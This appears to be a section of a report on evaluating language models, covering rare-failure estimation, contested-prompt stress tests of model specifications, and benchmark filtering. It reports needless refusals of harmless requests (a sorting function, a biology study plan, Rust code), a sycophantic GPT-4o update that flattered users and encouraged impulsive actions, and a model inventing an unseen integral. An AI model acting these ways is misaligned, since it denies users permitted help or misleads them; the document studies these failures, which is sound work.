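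RareTrap starts with up to 1,000 artificial prompts and keeps the tenth that produce the longest answers. It generates variations on those prompts, discards any whose answers are too short, and repeats the process with a higher threshold. For NVIDIA's Nemotron Nano 9B, a tenth of the prompts produced at least 637 tokens, and a tenth of that group would produce at least 1,267. Among prompts above the second threshold, 93% reached 20,000 tokens. Multiplying these fractions (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.93) gives an estimated 0.93% probability that a prompt produces an answer that long. The estimate required 2,800 answers.

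Eshra and colleagues tested ten models with publicly available weights on the same source of prompts. The estimated probability that a response would reach 20,000 tokens ranged from 0.13% for Nemotron 3.5 Lightning to 100% for Phi-4-reasoning. Among commercial models at high reasoning settings, it was 1.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 0.03% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. Nearly all of GPT-5.4's overlong responses consisted entirely of hidden reasoning, so the user would have received no answer. A safety filter blocked 73% of the prompts sent to Claude, which probably lowered its figure.

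The researchers compared RareTrap with random sampling in four cases, and its average estimates fell within the 95% intervals from random sampling. They didn't validate the much smaller probabilities it can also estimate. The study covers only long and repetitive answers, which a program can measure. Measuring bad medical advice would require a reliable judge for every answer.

Another approach is to keep the prompt the same and look for rare answers to it. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses importance sampling, which draws answers from a modified process that produces failures more often, then corrects for the difference. If the modified process makes a particular harmful answer 100 times as likely, each occurrence counts as one hundredth. For most prompts from StrongREJECT, a benchmark of harmful requests, 1,000 of these samples gave about the same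 estimate as 10,000 ordinary ones.

Developers may also want realistic examples of a rare failure so they can study and fix it. *PosteriorBench* (2026) compares methods for generating such examples, using behaviours that a program can detect, such as profanity or switching languages. No earlier training method did better than the simple baseline of sampling normally until there are enough real examples and then training the model on them. That baseline is least practical for the rarest failures, because collecting the first examples takes so long.

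### The GPT-4o update

On Friday 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the update as noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

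Before the release, OpenAI's usual tests of mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness had generally looked good. A small group of users had tried the update in an A/B test, which compares two versions on live traffic, and seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because users had responded well, and later called that decision wrong.

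OpenAI's account of this case mostly suggests that the problem was a missing test rather than a good average hiding bad results, because none of its release tests specifically measured sycophancy. The A/B tests recorded thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers and patterns of use, and a user who enjoys being flattered may rate a flattering answer highly.

Looking at the tail of those ratings might not have helped. If users rewarded agreement, the worst 5% of ratings would have gone to answers that were too blunt, while the most sycophantic answers would have been rated near the top. CVaR only captures the answers that score lowest on whatever the scorer measures. The update also added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal, which OpenAI believes weakened the signal that had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI said in an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in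 GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

Averaging may still have contributed, since a small number of harmful conversations would hardly change the overall approval rate. OpenAI's account doesn't break down the results by type of conversation, so how much this mattered is unclear. The company's main remedy was to add sycophancy tests to its release process. It also promised to block releases over problems with a model's behaviour, even when A/B tests look good. An evaluator who scored each answer for sycophancy could compare the average with the worst cases.

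### Unstable estimates and artificial prompts

Critics object that tail measures rest on too few results. The worst 5% of 200 prompts is only ten prompts. If a judge changes one of their scores from 1 to 7, and that prompt stays among the lowest ten, the average of the ten (CVaR) rises by 0.6, while the overall average rises by 0.03. A developer could easily mistake the larger rise for a real improvement.

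Tail estimates also depend heavily on where the prompts come from. RareTrap builds its prompts from the vocabulary of a chosen language model. Nemotron Nano gave answers of at least 20,000 tokens to 54.5% of the prompts built from its own vocabulary, compared with 0.93% of those built from a small Qwen model's. An average also depends on the mix of prompts, but usually less. In the earlier example, an equal mix of writing and factual prompts lowered the average by only two points.

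Eshra and colleagues accept that their figures don't estimate how often these failures happen in real use, but argue that a fixed source of prompts still allows a fair comparison between models. Their results give this some support. When they tested Nemotron 3.5 Lightning and Qwen3.8-27B with two sources of prompts, the same model had the higher estimate with both sources, for overlong answers and for repetition. However, the estimates in one of the four comparisons were close, at 5.7% and 5.0%, and two models are too few to show that rankings generally stay the same when the prompts change.

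A more direct answer is to use real conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), OpenAI researchers took past conversations with identifying details removed, had a new model write the next reply, and counted the unwanted behaviours. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reports that the researchers tested this method on four GPT-5-series models and about 1.3 million conversations. For GPT-5.4, they finalised their forecasts before looking at data from real use.

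The post *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports results for behaviours whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted whether they would become more or less common 92% of the time, compared with 54% for a test built from deliberately challenging prompts. This is good evidence for drawing prompts from real use, although predicting the direction of a change is easier than predicting a failure rate. Tasks in which a model uses outside tools were the hardest to simulate, because the files and services involved may have changed since the original conversation.

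Replaying conversations also can't measure the rarest failures. If 1.3 million of them produced none, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate would still be about 2.3 per million, or roughly 12 failures a day on a service with 5 million daily conversations. To learn about anything rarer, an evaluator has to extrapolate or search for prompts that cause the failure. A search can find a dangerous answer that random sampling would miss, but it can't show how often users will encounter that answer unless it tracks how likely each prompt was.

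## The case for testing on contested prompts

Two companies can both instruct their chatbots to be helpful and avoid harm, yet end up with products that behave very differently. On most requests, the same answer satisfies both instructions. The products diverge when a helpful answer might also do harm, and a random sample of prompts may contain few such cases. Advocates of testing on contested prompts argue that these cases deserve the most attention because they show how a model responds when its developer's rules leave the answer open.

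Developers often write a *model specification*, a document stating how a model should behave. OpenAI calls its version the Model Spec, and Anthropic calls its version a constitution.

### Where the rules leave a choice

In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) give the example of a user who feels tired and has trouble concentrating. One answer is to see a doctor now, because the cause could be depression, diabetes or even a brain tumour. Another is to relax and get enough sleep. Raters who care most about referring people to experts may prefer the warning, while those who care most about keeping users calm may prefer the reassurance.

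To find out how often principles conflict, the researchers took pairs of answers from two datasets of human comparisons about safety and had GPT-4o judge which answer, if either, each of 21 principles favoured. At least two principles favoured different answers on about 15% to 20% of the pairs.

Only prompts that bring two principles into conflict show which one a model puts first. If "be helpful" and "avoid harm" both favour the same answer, a model that gives it could be following either. Two models with opposite priorities could therefore get identical scores on a test without such prompts.

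Unclear priorities can also produce contradictory training signals. In Constitutional AI, a training method from Anthropic, a model compares possible answers using a written principle drawn at random for each comparison. If helpfulness and safety conflict, one draw can reward complying with the request and the next can reward refusing. Human raters have a similar problem. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) points out that principles such as "avoid harm" and "respect free speech" don't settle in advance how to weigh one against another, so whoever compares the answers has to decide.

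Zhang, Sleight and colleagues conclude that models trained on similar principles shouldn't differ dramatically unless those principles are contradictory or ambiguous. If they are right, a developer can use disagreement between models to find the parts of a specification that need rewriting. *Mind the Gap* (2026), a study of models' stated preferences and actual choices, repeats this argument and treats such tests as useful for assessing risk.

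### Building the stress test

The stress test by Zhang and colleagues started with a list of 3,307 values that Anthropic's Claude models had expressed in real conversations. The researchers drew 150,000 random pairs from the list and had a model write a user's question for each pair, so that the answer would have to trade one value against the other. Claude 4 Opus, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3 each wrote about a third of the questions.

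Many of these questions were mild, so the researchers also had each one rewritten twice, with the user leaning heavily towards one value and then towards the other. A neutral question might ask whether an internet company should charge low-income communities less, which sets social equity against business effectiveness. In a biased version, the user might be convinced that lower prices would ruin the company. After removing refusals and unfinished attempts, the researchers had more than 410,000 prompts, about 300,000 of them distinct enough to draw different behaviour from models.

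Five Claude models, five OpenAI models, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4 then answered the prompts. Claude 4 Opus described seven possible strategies for each value, from extreme opposition (0) to extreme support (6), and a judge matched each answer to one of them. The researchers used this method because asking a judge for scores directly often gives inconsistent results.

Suppose a user wants a job reference for a well-liked employee that leaves out two warnings for lateness. The two values are honesty and kindness, and the twelve models score as follows:

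| Value | Scores | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | Four models score 5, four score 3, four score 1 | 3.00 | √((4 × 2² + 4 × 0² + 4 × 2²) ÷ 12) = 1.63 |
| Kindness | Eight models score 5, four score 4 | 4.67 | 0.47 |

The disagreement score is the larger standard deviation, 1.63, so the prompt passes the threshold of 1.5 even though the models hardly differ on kindness. If the four lowest honesty scores were 2 instead of 1, the disagreement score would be 1.25 and the prompt would fail. One outlying score is rarely enough to pass the threshold, since even eleven scores of 5 and one of 0 give a standard deviation of only 1.38.

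Many prompts were close to duplicates, so the researchers gave each one an embedding, a list of numbers that places prompts with similar meanings near each other. They then built the final set one prompt at a time, choosing each by its disagreement score and its distance from the prompts already chosen, and stopped when the product of the two fell below 0.8. Roughly, a prompt with a disagreement score of 2 had to be 0.4 away from its nearest neighbour in the set, and one with a score of 1.6 had to be 0.5 away. The procedure therefore favours divisive prompts both through the threshold and when it removes duplicates.

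This left 43,960 prompts with high disagreement among all twelve models. A separate set of 26,295 had high disagreement among the five OpenAI models, which share a specification.

### How often every model failed

The researchers next checked the OpenAI models' answers against the Model Spec, which they describe as the only detailed specification then public. Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were each given the whole document, a prompt and one answer, and rated the answer compliant, non-compliant or ambiguous. An answer failed if at least two of the three rated it non-compliant or ambiguous.

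| Result for the five OpenAI models | Random scenarios | High disagreement among all twelve models | High disagreement among OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pass | 76.1% | 39.3% | 17.9% |
| At least one fails | 23.9% | 60.7% | 82.1% |
| All fail | 1.1% | 3.6% | 5.1% |

Each column comes from 1,000 scenarios. Zhang and colleagues focus on the bottom row. If five models give very different answers and the rules are clear, at least one should usually be acceptable. If all five fail, the rules may make compliance impossible.

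Some cases revealed a plausible contradiction in the Model Spec. Models are supposed to assume that users have good intentions, but the spec also restricts dangerous information. When a user asks for something risky that could have a legitimate research purpose, helping may break one rule and refusing may break the other. Other cases depended on how the rules were interpreted. Two models gave opposite but reasonable advice about charging different prices in richer and poorer regions, and both failed the requirement to take an objective point of view.

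Complete failures were 4.6 times as common in scenarios where the OpenAI models disagreed strongly as in random scenarios. This compares 51 scenarios with 11, so the 95% interval is wide, at roughly 2.4 to 8.8 times. The researchers also sampled scenarios from different levels of disagreement, and the complete failure rate rose from 0.7% at the lowest level to 9.7% at the highest. The upper figure in their headline claim of a 5-fold to 13-fold increase comes from comparing these two levels.

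The rates also depend heavily on the judges. If one judge's objection is enough for an answer to fail, the failure rate at the highest level of disagreement is 49.4% instead of 9.7%. Of 5,000 answers, Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1%, while o3 and Gemini flagged about 36% each, and the Fleiss' kappa for these judges was only 0.42.

Zhang and colleagues treat this low agreement as further evidence that the Model Spec is unclear. In one example, a parent wanted a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change. The chatbot supplied one, and o3 judged it acceptable because it contained nothing false. Claude 4 Sonnet judged that it broke the rule on factual accuracy by leaving out well-established theories. The researchers checked the judges' disagreements and report that most came from different readings of the rules, not mistakes.

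### Does disagreement point to a faulty specification?

In 94.9% of the scenarios where OpenAI's models disagreed strongly with each other, at least one still passed. In 77.0%, some passed and others failed. The judges accepted at least one answer in those cases, so the simplest explanation for the failures is that some models follow the rules less well than others.

Zhang and colleagues also see a problem in some scenarios where every model passed. In one, a user asked how to build tools for self-defence in a dangerous area. All the OpenAI models declined to explain how to make a firearm from household items, but only some suggested other ways to stay safe. The researchers conclude that the Model Spec lacks the detail to distinguish a good answer from an acceptable one. But if a specification is at fault both when every model fails and when every model passes, this test can hardly show that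 a specification is sound. A developer may also have deliberately allowed different answers.

Disagreement between models is still useful for deciding what to check. To find 50 scenarios in which all five models fail, a reviewer would have to read about 4,500 scenarios chosen at random, but only about 1,000 from the set where OpenAI's models disagree most. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026), which compares many models on the same application, recommends using disagreement in this way. In that project, the team tried a second model to save money, and its disagreement with the main model exposed a wrong translation that had already been accepted. The team needed stronger evidence than the disagreement itself to settle which model was right.

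Agreement among models is weaker evidence that an answer is correct, because models share training data and habits. In the stress test, all five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines cause more harm than good. The judges failed every refusal because the Model Spec says that no topic is off limits. Searching only for prompts on which models disagree would have missed this case.

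Models can also disagree for reasons unrelated to a specification. Anthropic put an extra filter for biological risks on Claude 4 Opus but not on Claude 4 Sonnet, so Opus refused harmless requests such as a study plan for synthetic biology. In another case, larger models refused to write code using "unsafe", an ordinary feature of the programming language Rust, while smaller ones helped. These needless refusals are failures by particular models, so they don't make the prompts contested.

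The twelve models may also disagree because the four companies want different behaviour, even if each company's specification is clear. The set based only on OpenAI's models avoids this problem, but those models still differ in size and training. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't show that specifications are the only cause of the disagreement.

The design of the prompts may explain part of the link between disagreement and failure. A user who pushes hard for one value could make models both diverge and break a clear rule, so disagreement and failure would rise together even if the specification had no gaps. The prompts are also artificial, so the rates don't measure how often real users encounter these conflicts. Serious biological and chemical risks are underrepresented because the models writing the prompts refused many dangerous topics.

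Using models as judges raises further doubts. Claude 4 Opus wrote the scales used to score it and other models, and o3 helped judge the compliance of five models, including itself. The researchers leave human feedback on the scenarios to future work, so the study can't show that people would split over the same prompts.

### Changing the rule instead of the model

A more direct test keeps the conversations and judges the same and changes how the judges interpret the rules. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem et al., 2025) reports such a test using WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. Five openly available models judged whether the chatbot's answers complied with 56 rules adapted from Claude's constitution.

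For 20 of the rules, at least one judge dissented in more than half of the conversations. The two most disputed rules, one about recognising a right to equality and the other about desiring only humanity's benefit, had a dissenter in more than 85% of conversations. Some of this disagreement may be about whether a rule applies. If a user asks for a recipe, one judge may pass an answer that doesn't mention equality, and another may fail it for not recognising the right.

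He and colleagues then took the five most divisive rules and tried twelve kinds of guidance, such as reading the rule narrowly or reading it broadly for its purpose. The judges disagreed most, or nearly most, when they had no guidance. This is better evidence that unclear rules cause disagreement, because the rules' wording, the conversations and the judges stayed the same. But the benefit varied, and only a few kinds of guidance helped with the rule about humanity's benefit. Guidance can also produce agreement on a reading the developer never intended.

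Models may disagree about a prompt for reasons other than its ambiguity. *Not Self-Decidable* (2026) tests whether language models can tell which conditions an automated checker can verify. The models confidently gave opposite answers, and the same model sometimes reversed its answer when the question was reworded without changing its meaning. If the questions were truly ambiguous, the models should all have been unsure, though the paper accepts that reasonable people would split on some of them. An evaluator could apply the same check to a supposedly contested prompt by rewording it and asking each model several times. If a model keeps changing sides, its answer is weak evidence of its priorities.

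### Predicting what a model will do

Supporters also value contested prompts for what they reveal about a model's character. In the stress test, Claude models more often expressed ethical responsibility, OpenAI models efficiency, and Gemini and Grok emotional depth. On other values, such as business effectiveness, models from the same company varied widely.

Zhang and colleagues counted an answer as an outlier if it differed by at least four points from the answers of nine or more of the other eleven models. Grok 4 produced the most outliers, often by answering requests that other models considered harmful. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came second because it sometimes refused harmless requests. When a student asked for a simple sorting function for an assignment, it offered to teach sorting instead.

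If these differences reflect stable priorities, they should predict what a model does elsewhere. A researcher who signs as Tim tested this in a follow-up post on the Alignment Forum, a site for research on AI safety. He treated each of the 43,960 prompts as a contest between two values and ranked the values for each model using the Bradley-Terry method, which Arena also uses to rank chatbots. He corrected for prompts that favoured one value.

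He fitted the rankings on 90% of the prompts and used them to predict which value would win on the other 10%, where guessing would be right half the time. Accuracy was 88.1% for Grok 4 and 85.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only 62.6% for o3 and 62.4% for o4-mini. With 3,302 values in the data, each appears in about 27 prompts on average, so many individual rankings must be imprecise.

The post also reports a test of whether the rankings hold in longer conversations. An automated tool called Petri talked to four models and scored how strongly each expressed the values in 20 pairs. The rankings usually predicted which value a model would favour, though less well for GPT-4.1 mini, whose preferences were weaker. For example, Grok 4 ranked "dramatic craft" 7.10 points above "narrative restraint", which implies that it would favour drama almost every time. GPT-4.1 mini's gap was 1.73, which implies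 about 85% of the time.

This was a fairly easy test, because Tim used models whose rankings had predicted well and value pairs with large expected differences. Even so, the rankings predicted differences between two models only for some combinations.

The models' value rankings didn't help to predict refusals. Tim rewrote borderline requests to include a value that the model ranked highly, expecting it to refuse less often. Across all models, this made no difference. Grok 4 was more willing to answer some of the rewritten requests, but he notes that this could be chance. He suggests that training may give models firm rules about refusals that outweigh their other priorities. If so, a model's choices on contested prompts may be more useful for predicting the tone of a story it writes than for predicting its response to a dangerous request.

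### Disputed political prompts on Arena

The stress test used invented users, but real users ask contested questions too. In *Who Defines "Best"?*, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026) searched for such questions among 135,634 votes cast on Arena between April and July 2025. They used three LLM judges to identify 1,158 prompts about political or historical disputes within the history and geopolitics category. That is less than 1% of the votes, too few to move a model's overall rating much.

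The judges then decided whether each of the 2,316 answers presented several viewpoints or took a side. Only 139 (6%) took a side, and 22 were refusals. Direct requests for a value judgement, such as whether Israel or Palestine is right, drew one-sided answers more often, with 19 such answers to 88 prompts.

In 81 comparisons, one answer took a side, the other didn't, and the voter picked a winner. The answers that took a side won 54% of these votes, with a 95% interval of 44% to 65%. The votes show no clear preference, though the researchers had expected balanced answers to do better. The model Kimi K2 ranked 16 places lower on disputed prompts than overall. It took a side in about 30% of its comparisons on those prompts, though the sample was small.

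Jung and colleagues argue that a single ranking merges conflicting political values and could reward models for agreeing with whichever group votes most. Their results are consistent with this but don't establish it, because they don't include the voters' own views. A near-even split over many prompts also doesn't show that people would split on each one. Voters might agree that a one-sided answer is better for a question about a massacre and worse for one about an election.

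Deciding what counts as taking a side is difficult. Three people labelled 278 of the answers, and their agreement was only 0.576 on Krippendorff's alpha, another chance-corrected measure. The three LLM judges reached 0.656.

Selecting prompts by model disagreement can miss questions that divide people. The models avoided taking a side in 94% of their answers to these political questions. If every model answers a divisive question with a balanced summary, the question gets a low disagreement score and may never enter the test.

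### Selecting for conflict or for divergence

Another way to find hard cases is to generate scenarios in which values conflict. Liu, Ghate and colleagues describe a system for this, ConflictScope, in *Generative Value Conflicts Reveal LLM Priorities*. It takes any list of values, writes scenarios for every pair, and keeps those that resemble real requests and contain a genuine conflict. In one, a woman asks a chatbot whether to tell her 74-year-old mother, who has cancer, that the disease is terminal. Honesty favours full disclosure, while avoiding harm favours talking about comfort.

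ConflictScope aims for scenarios that divide models, and its developers measure success partly by how often models choose different actions. They also compare how models rate each action, from forbidden through permissible to required. Two models might both choose disclosure, but one might rate it as required and the other as only permissible.

The system can present a scenario as a multiple-choice question or as a conversation with a simulated user. Models prioritize helpfulness more in the conversations, so an evaluator who used only multiple-choice questions could misjudge a chatbot's priorities in ordinary use.

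In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) selected prompts directly for divergence. They wanted ethical dilemmas without an obvious answer to test whether models can predict their own decisions. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote 750 dilemmas, one for every combination of six moral conflicts, five relationships, five settings and five complications. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Kimi K2 and Grok 4.1 Fast then each gave a probability of choosing option A over option B, and the researchers averaged five responses from each model.

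They compared the three averages using *Jensen-Shannon divergence*, which measures how far a group of probability distributions lies from its own average. They kept a dilemma if the result was above 0.2, and 196 of the 750 passed. Here are three invented dilemmas, with the divergence in bits:

| Judges' probabilities of choosing A | Divergence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 90%, 50%, 10% | 0.35 | Keep |
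| 70%, 50%, 30% | 0.08 | Discard |
| 50%, 50%, 50% | 0 | Discard |

The filter discards the last dilemma because every judge finds its two options equally good, though many people would consider it the hardest of the three. The filter keeps dilemmas on which models lean in different directions, which is how the researchers define "controversy". This suits a study that needs varied answers from models. But the choice of judges affects which dilemmas remain, and later testing the judge models on the same set can be unfair to them. Finding dilemmas that divide people requires asking people, as CoVal did by collecting human judgements on value-laden prompts.

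## The case for leaving contested prompts out of general evaluations

Drawing on people's judgments, Zhang, Wang and colleagues argue in *Diverging Preferences* that a test of general ability should use only prompts on which raters agree. When raters disagree, an evaluator who picks one answer as the winner is rewarding a taste or a policy rather than ability.

Suppose a test has 1,000 prompts, and raters would agree on the better answer for 700 of them. Model A beats model B on 60% of those 700. The other 300 are contested, and the LLM judge is biased toward long answers, so the wordier model B wins 75% of them. Model A then loses overall, with a win rate of 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 25% = 49.5%.

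Contested prompts can weaken a comparison even if the judge has no bias. If A and B each won 150 of the 300 contested prompts, A would win 57% of all 1,000 prompts, about 4.5 standard errors above an even split. A wins 60% of the 700 agreed prompts, which is 5.4 standard errors above an even split, so in this case the smaller test separates the models better.

### Mostly length and format

MultiPref's raters compared two answers directly and diverged on about 39% of pairs. HelpSteer2's raters scored each answer from 1 to 5 and diverged on 24%. For HelpSteer2, the researchers counted a one-point difference as a slight preference and a larger one as significant. The original HelpSteer2 release had left out pairs with high disagreement, so the researchers went back to the individual ratings and published them.

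The researchers drew up a list of causes from 100 random splits in each collection, and three of the researchers then labelled 50 more splits from each. A split can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Cause | What raters disagree about | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | How much detail to give | 38% | 44% |
| Format | Whether to use paragraphs, lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
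| Underspecified task | Which reading of the prompt to answer | 20% | 22% |
| Refuse or refuse | Which way of declining is better | 20% | 0% |
| Safety | Whether a risk justifies declining | 16% | 0% |
| Errors | Whether an answer is wrong, and how much it matters | 14% | 24% |
| Aesthetic taste | Which poem or story is better | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | How much the user already knows | 10% | 10% |
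| Comply or refuse | Whether to answer at all | 5% | 4% |
| Capabilities | Whether to attempt a task the model may not manage | 4% | 4% |

The samples were small, and the three labellers agreed only moderately on the causes, with a kappa of just under 0.6. Still, verbosity ranks first in both columns, and moral or political dispute has no category of its own. Such disputes appear mainly among the refusals. For example, two models objected in different ways to a question about why Latinos are "privileged".

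The mix of disputes depends on where the prompts come from. Some of MultiPref's prompts come from a harmlessness dataset, which helps explain why safety disputes are common in MultiPref and absent from the HelpSteer2 sample. A test made of political questions would produce a different mix.

By Zhang and colleagues' count, more than 75% of the disagreements involved matters such as length, technical depth or how to read an unclear prompt, where both sides can be reasonable. They don't treat these splits as noise, and they object to scoring methods that record such a split as a win for one response.

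### How an LLM judge handles a split

The researchers gave an LLM judge Arena-Hard's instructions and counted how often it named a winner in contested pairs. They think an ideal judge would call a tie when people's preferences diverge.

| Human raters' votes | MultiPref: judge names a winner | HelpSteer2: judge names a winner |
|---|---|---|
| No one rejected the majority's choice | 73.1% | 64.6% |
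| Most called a tie | 42.6% | 51.9% |
| Preferences diverged | 73.8% | 57.3% |
| Preferences diverged, significantly on both sides | 76.0% | 65.0% |

On MultiPref, the judge could recognise some ties, but it named a winner as often when raters disagreed as when they agreed. On HelpSteer2, it named a winner somewhat less often when raters disagreed, but the gap could be chance, since there were about 150 pairs with disagreement and 300 with agreement.

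Naming a winner is sometimes reasonable even when annotators disagree. A vote of three to one counts as diverging if anyone had a significant preference, and an evaluator who wants to know what most users like would want the majority's answer to win. The objection to naming a winner is stronger when the judge consistently favours one policy. On diverging pairs where one model complied with a request and the other refused, the complying answer won 68% of the time and lost 18%.

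The judge also favoured some kinds of refusal over others. When only one of two refusals encouraged the user to seek professional help, that one won 77% of the time. In the same kind of comparison, refusals that criticised the request or the user's values won 65% of the time, and those that plainly stated the model couldn't comply won 22%. A developer that had chosen short, neutral refusals would lose on most of these prompts, however well its model did on others.

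Unclear requests had a similar problem. The researchers compared two acceptable kinds of response to underspecified prompts from CocoNot, a dataset about when models should decline or hold back. Responses that covered several possible meanings averaged 8.48 out of 10, while those that asked the user to clarify averaged 6.94. Many users may well prefer an immediate answer, which would justify part of this gap.

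### Predicting the spread of ratings

Most benchmarks don't have several human ratings for every answer, so an evaluator needs another way to find contested prompts. Zhang and colleagues started with *reward models*, which developers train on human preferences to score answers. A standard one gives each answer a single number. On MultiPref, one such model gave the answer it scored higher an average 79% chance of being preferred when raters agreed and 80% when they diverged, so its confidence didn't indicate whether raters disagreed.

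The researchers therefore trained reward models to predict a distribution of ratings. One version predicts an average and a variance for each answer. Another predicts what share of raters would give each score from 1 to 5, and learns from every individual rating instead of the majority's. The second version gives a simple measure of how divisive an answer is:

divisiveness = predicted share of 1s × predicted share of 5s

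Here are three invented answers:

| Predicted ratings | Divisiveness |
|---|---|
| 30% give it 1, 30% give it 5, the rest fall between | 0.09 |
| 2% give it 1, 60% give it 5, the rest fall between | 0.012 |
| 50% give it 2, 50% give it 4 | 0 |

The highest possible value is 0.25, when half the raters give 1 and half give 5. The formula can miss disagreement, as in the last row, where raters are evenly divided between 2 and 4 but the value is zero because nobody chose an extreme score.

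AUROC measures how well a model finds diverging pairs. It is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen diverging pair above a randomly chosen agreed one, so guessing gives 0.5. The version that predicts all five ratings reached 0.648 on HelpSteer2, and the one that predicts an average and a variance reached 0.615 on MultiPref. Standard reward models scored between 0.40 and 0.49, slightly worse than guessing.

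An AUROC of 0.648 is still low for deciding what to delete. Suppose 250 of 1,000 prompts are contested and an evaluator removes the 250 that the detector ranks highest. If the detector's scores for contested and uncontested prompts follow bell curves of equal width, about 95 of the removed prompts would be contested. The other 155 would be good test items, and 155 contested prompts would stay in the test.

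An LLM judge's uncertainty doesn't solve this either. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) compares the spread of a judge's possible scores with the spread of human scores. On 961 items from MT-Bench, a set of chatbot conversations, the two were weakly correlated in most settings and uncorrelated in one.

### Fifty prompts from WildBench

Zhang and colleagues tried their detector on WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests scored by an LLM judge. They calculated the divisiveness of each answer from the benchmark's five top-rated models and ranked the prompts by average divisiveness. Then they read the top 5%, which was 50 prompts.

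In 21 of the 50 prompts, some models complied and others refused, and WildBench's judge preferred the complying answer every time. Another eight prompts were underspecified. Six of those had an answer that asked for clarification, and that answer lost in five cases.

One of the three most divisive prompts was a request for a story about two Resident Evil characters, with a long, flirtatious fight. GPT-4 Turbo wrote it and scored 8 out of 10, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined and scored 4. People could reasonably disagree about whether a chatbot should write that story, but the judge scored complying as the better response.

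Another prompt linked to a picture of an integral and asked for it to be solved by three methods. GPT-4 Turbo replied that it couldn't view images and scored 3, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet thanked the user for the picture, started solving the integral, and scored 8. If the models received only the link, as GPT-4 Turbo's reply suggests, Claude invented an integral. Careful raters who knew this would agree that GPT-4 Turbo's answer was better, so the prompt isn't contested. Removing it would hide the judge's mistake, and with a better judge it would be a useful test of honesty.

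One of the three prompts ranked least divisive asked how governments could encourage walkable cities. Car-free streets divide voters, but the user asked how to achieve them, and two of the models gave similar lists of strategies that both scored 8. A filter based on this ranking, like one based on model disagreement, can miss a sensitive subject that every model answers uncontroversially.

Refusals made up 42% of the top 50, although length and format were the most common causes of human disagreement. The formula probably explains much of this, because a refusal can easily get a 1 from one person and a 5 from another, while a long answer is more likely to get a 3 and a 4. The researchers labelled only two kinds of dispute in the top 50, so other causes could account for the remaining prompts.

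### Refusals disappear from the score

Filtering out contested prompts removes many of those that show which requests a chatbot will refuse. In the specification stress test, Grok 4 stood out for answering requests that other models refused, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet for refusing harmless ones. A novelist or a school choosing between them would want to know this, but an average over uncontested prompts might rate the two models equally.

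Leaving contested prompts in the average doesn't tell the novelist much either. If a model refuses all 21 contested requests in a test of about 1,000 prompts and scores 4 instead of 8 on each, its average falls by only about 0.08 points. That could reverse the order of two close competitors, but nobody could work out the model's refusal policy from it.

Whether to remove a prompt also depends on what went wrong. A needless refusal is a failure by the model, and a detector with an AUROC of 0.648 is likely to confuse some needless refusals with real disagreements about safety. The researchers suggest that benchmark authors examine the prompts it flags before removing them. This makes the detector's low accuracy less serious, but someone still has to decide what counts as a reasonable refusal.

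Critics of agreement filters worry most about whose views the filters leave out. *The Consensus Trap* (2026) argues that high agreement statistics reward researchers for eliminating dissenting raters, and that the resulting consensus tends to reflect a Western, white and male perspective. Suppose 10% of people find an answer insulting and five raters judge it. The chance that none of the five comes from that group is 59%, in which case the prompt stays in the test and the answer is marked as good. Otherwise, a rule requiring unanimity removes the prompt, so the model loses no points for the insult in either case.

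### Other ways of filtering by agreement

Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) built *HelpSteer3-Preference*, a training dataset of more than 40,000 comparisons that shares three authors with *Diverging Preferences*. They removed some contested prompts entirely and kept others without the dissenting ratings. Three to five raters compared each pair of answers on a scale from −3 (the first answer is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). The researchers kept the three ratings closest to each other and dropped the pair if even those differed by more than two points, because the task was then probably too subjective or some raters had missed something.

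If the ratings are −3, −2, 1, 2 and 2, this method keeps 1, 2 and 2, records that the second answer is better, and discards the ratings of the two people who clearly preferred the first. The finished dataset has a weighted kappa of 0.890, which Wang and colleagues attribute partly to this filtering and partly to better recruitment and quality checks. That figure therefore doesn't measure how often people agree about chatbot answers.

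Several recent benchmarks remove contested items entirely. *BenchPreS* (2026) tests whether a chatbot that remembers a user's preferences knows when to apply them, and keeps only cases on which all three annotators agreed. A distinctive formatting style in a formal message, for example, struck some annotators as readable and others as inappropriate. *BenchPreS* excludes such cases on the grounds that a model's errors on them would be hard to interpret. *AURA-Eval* (2026), a test of how AI agents handle risk, used a lighter filter. After human review, it dropped four samples because the scenario was ambiguous and four because more than one label was defensible.

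Filtering out contested prompts may not leave only easy ones, because people can apparently agree on a judgement they find difficult. *PADMÉ* (2026), which covers test data for models that judge AI agents, gives some evidence of this. Its filter raised agreement among human annotators, but their average confidence on the pairs that remained was still only 1.51, on a scale where 1 means leaning towards an answer and 2 means certain.

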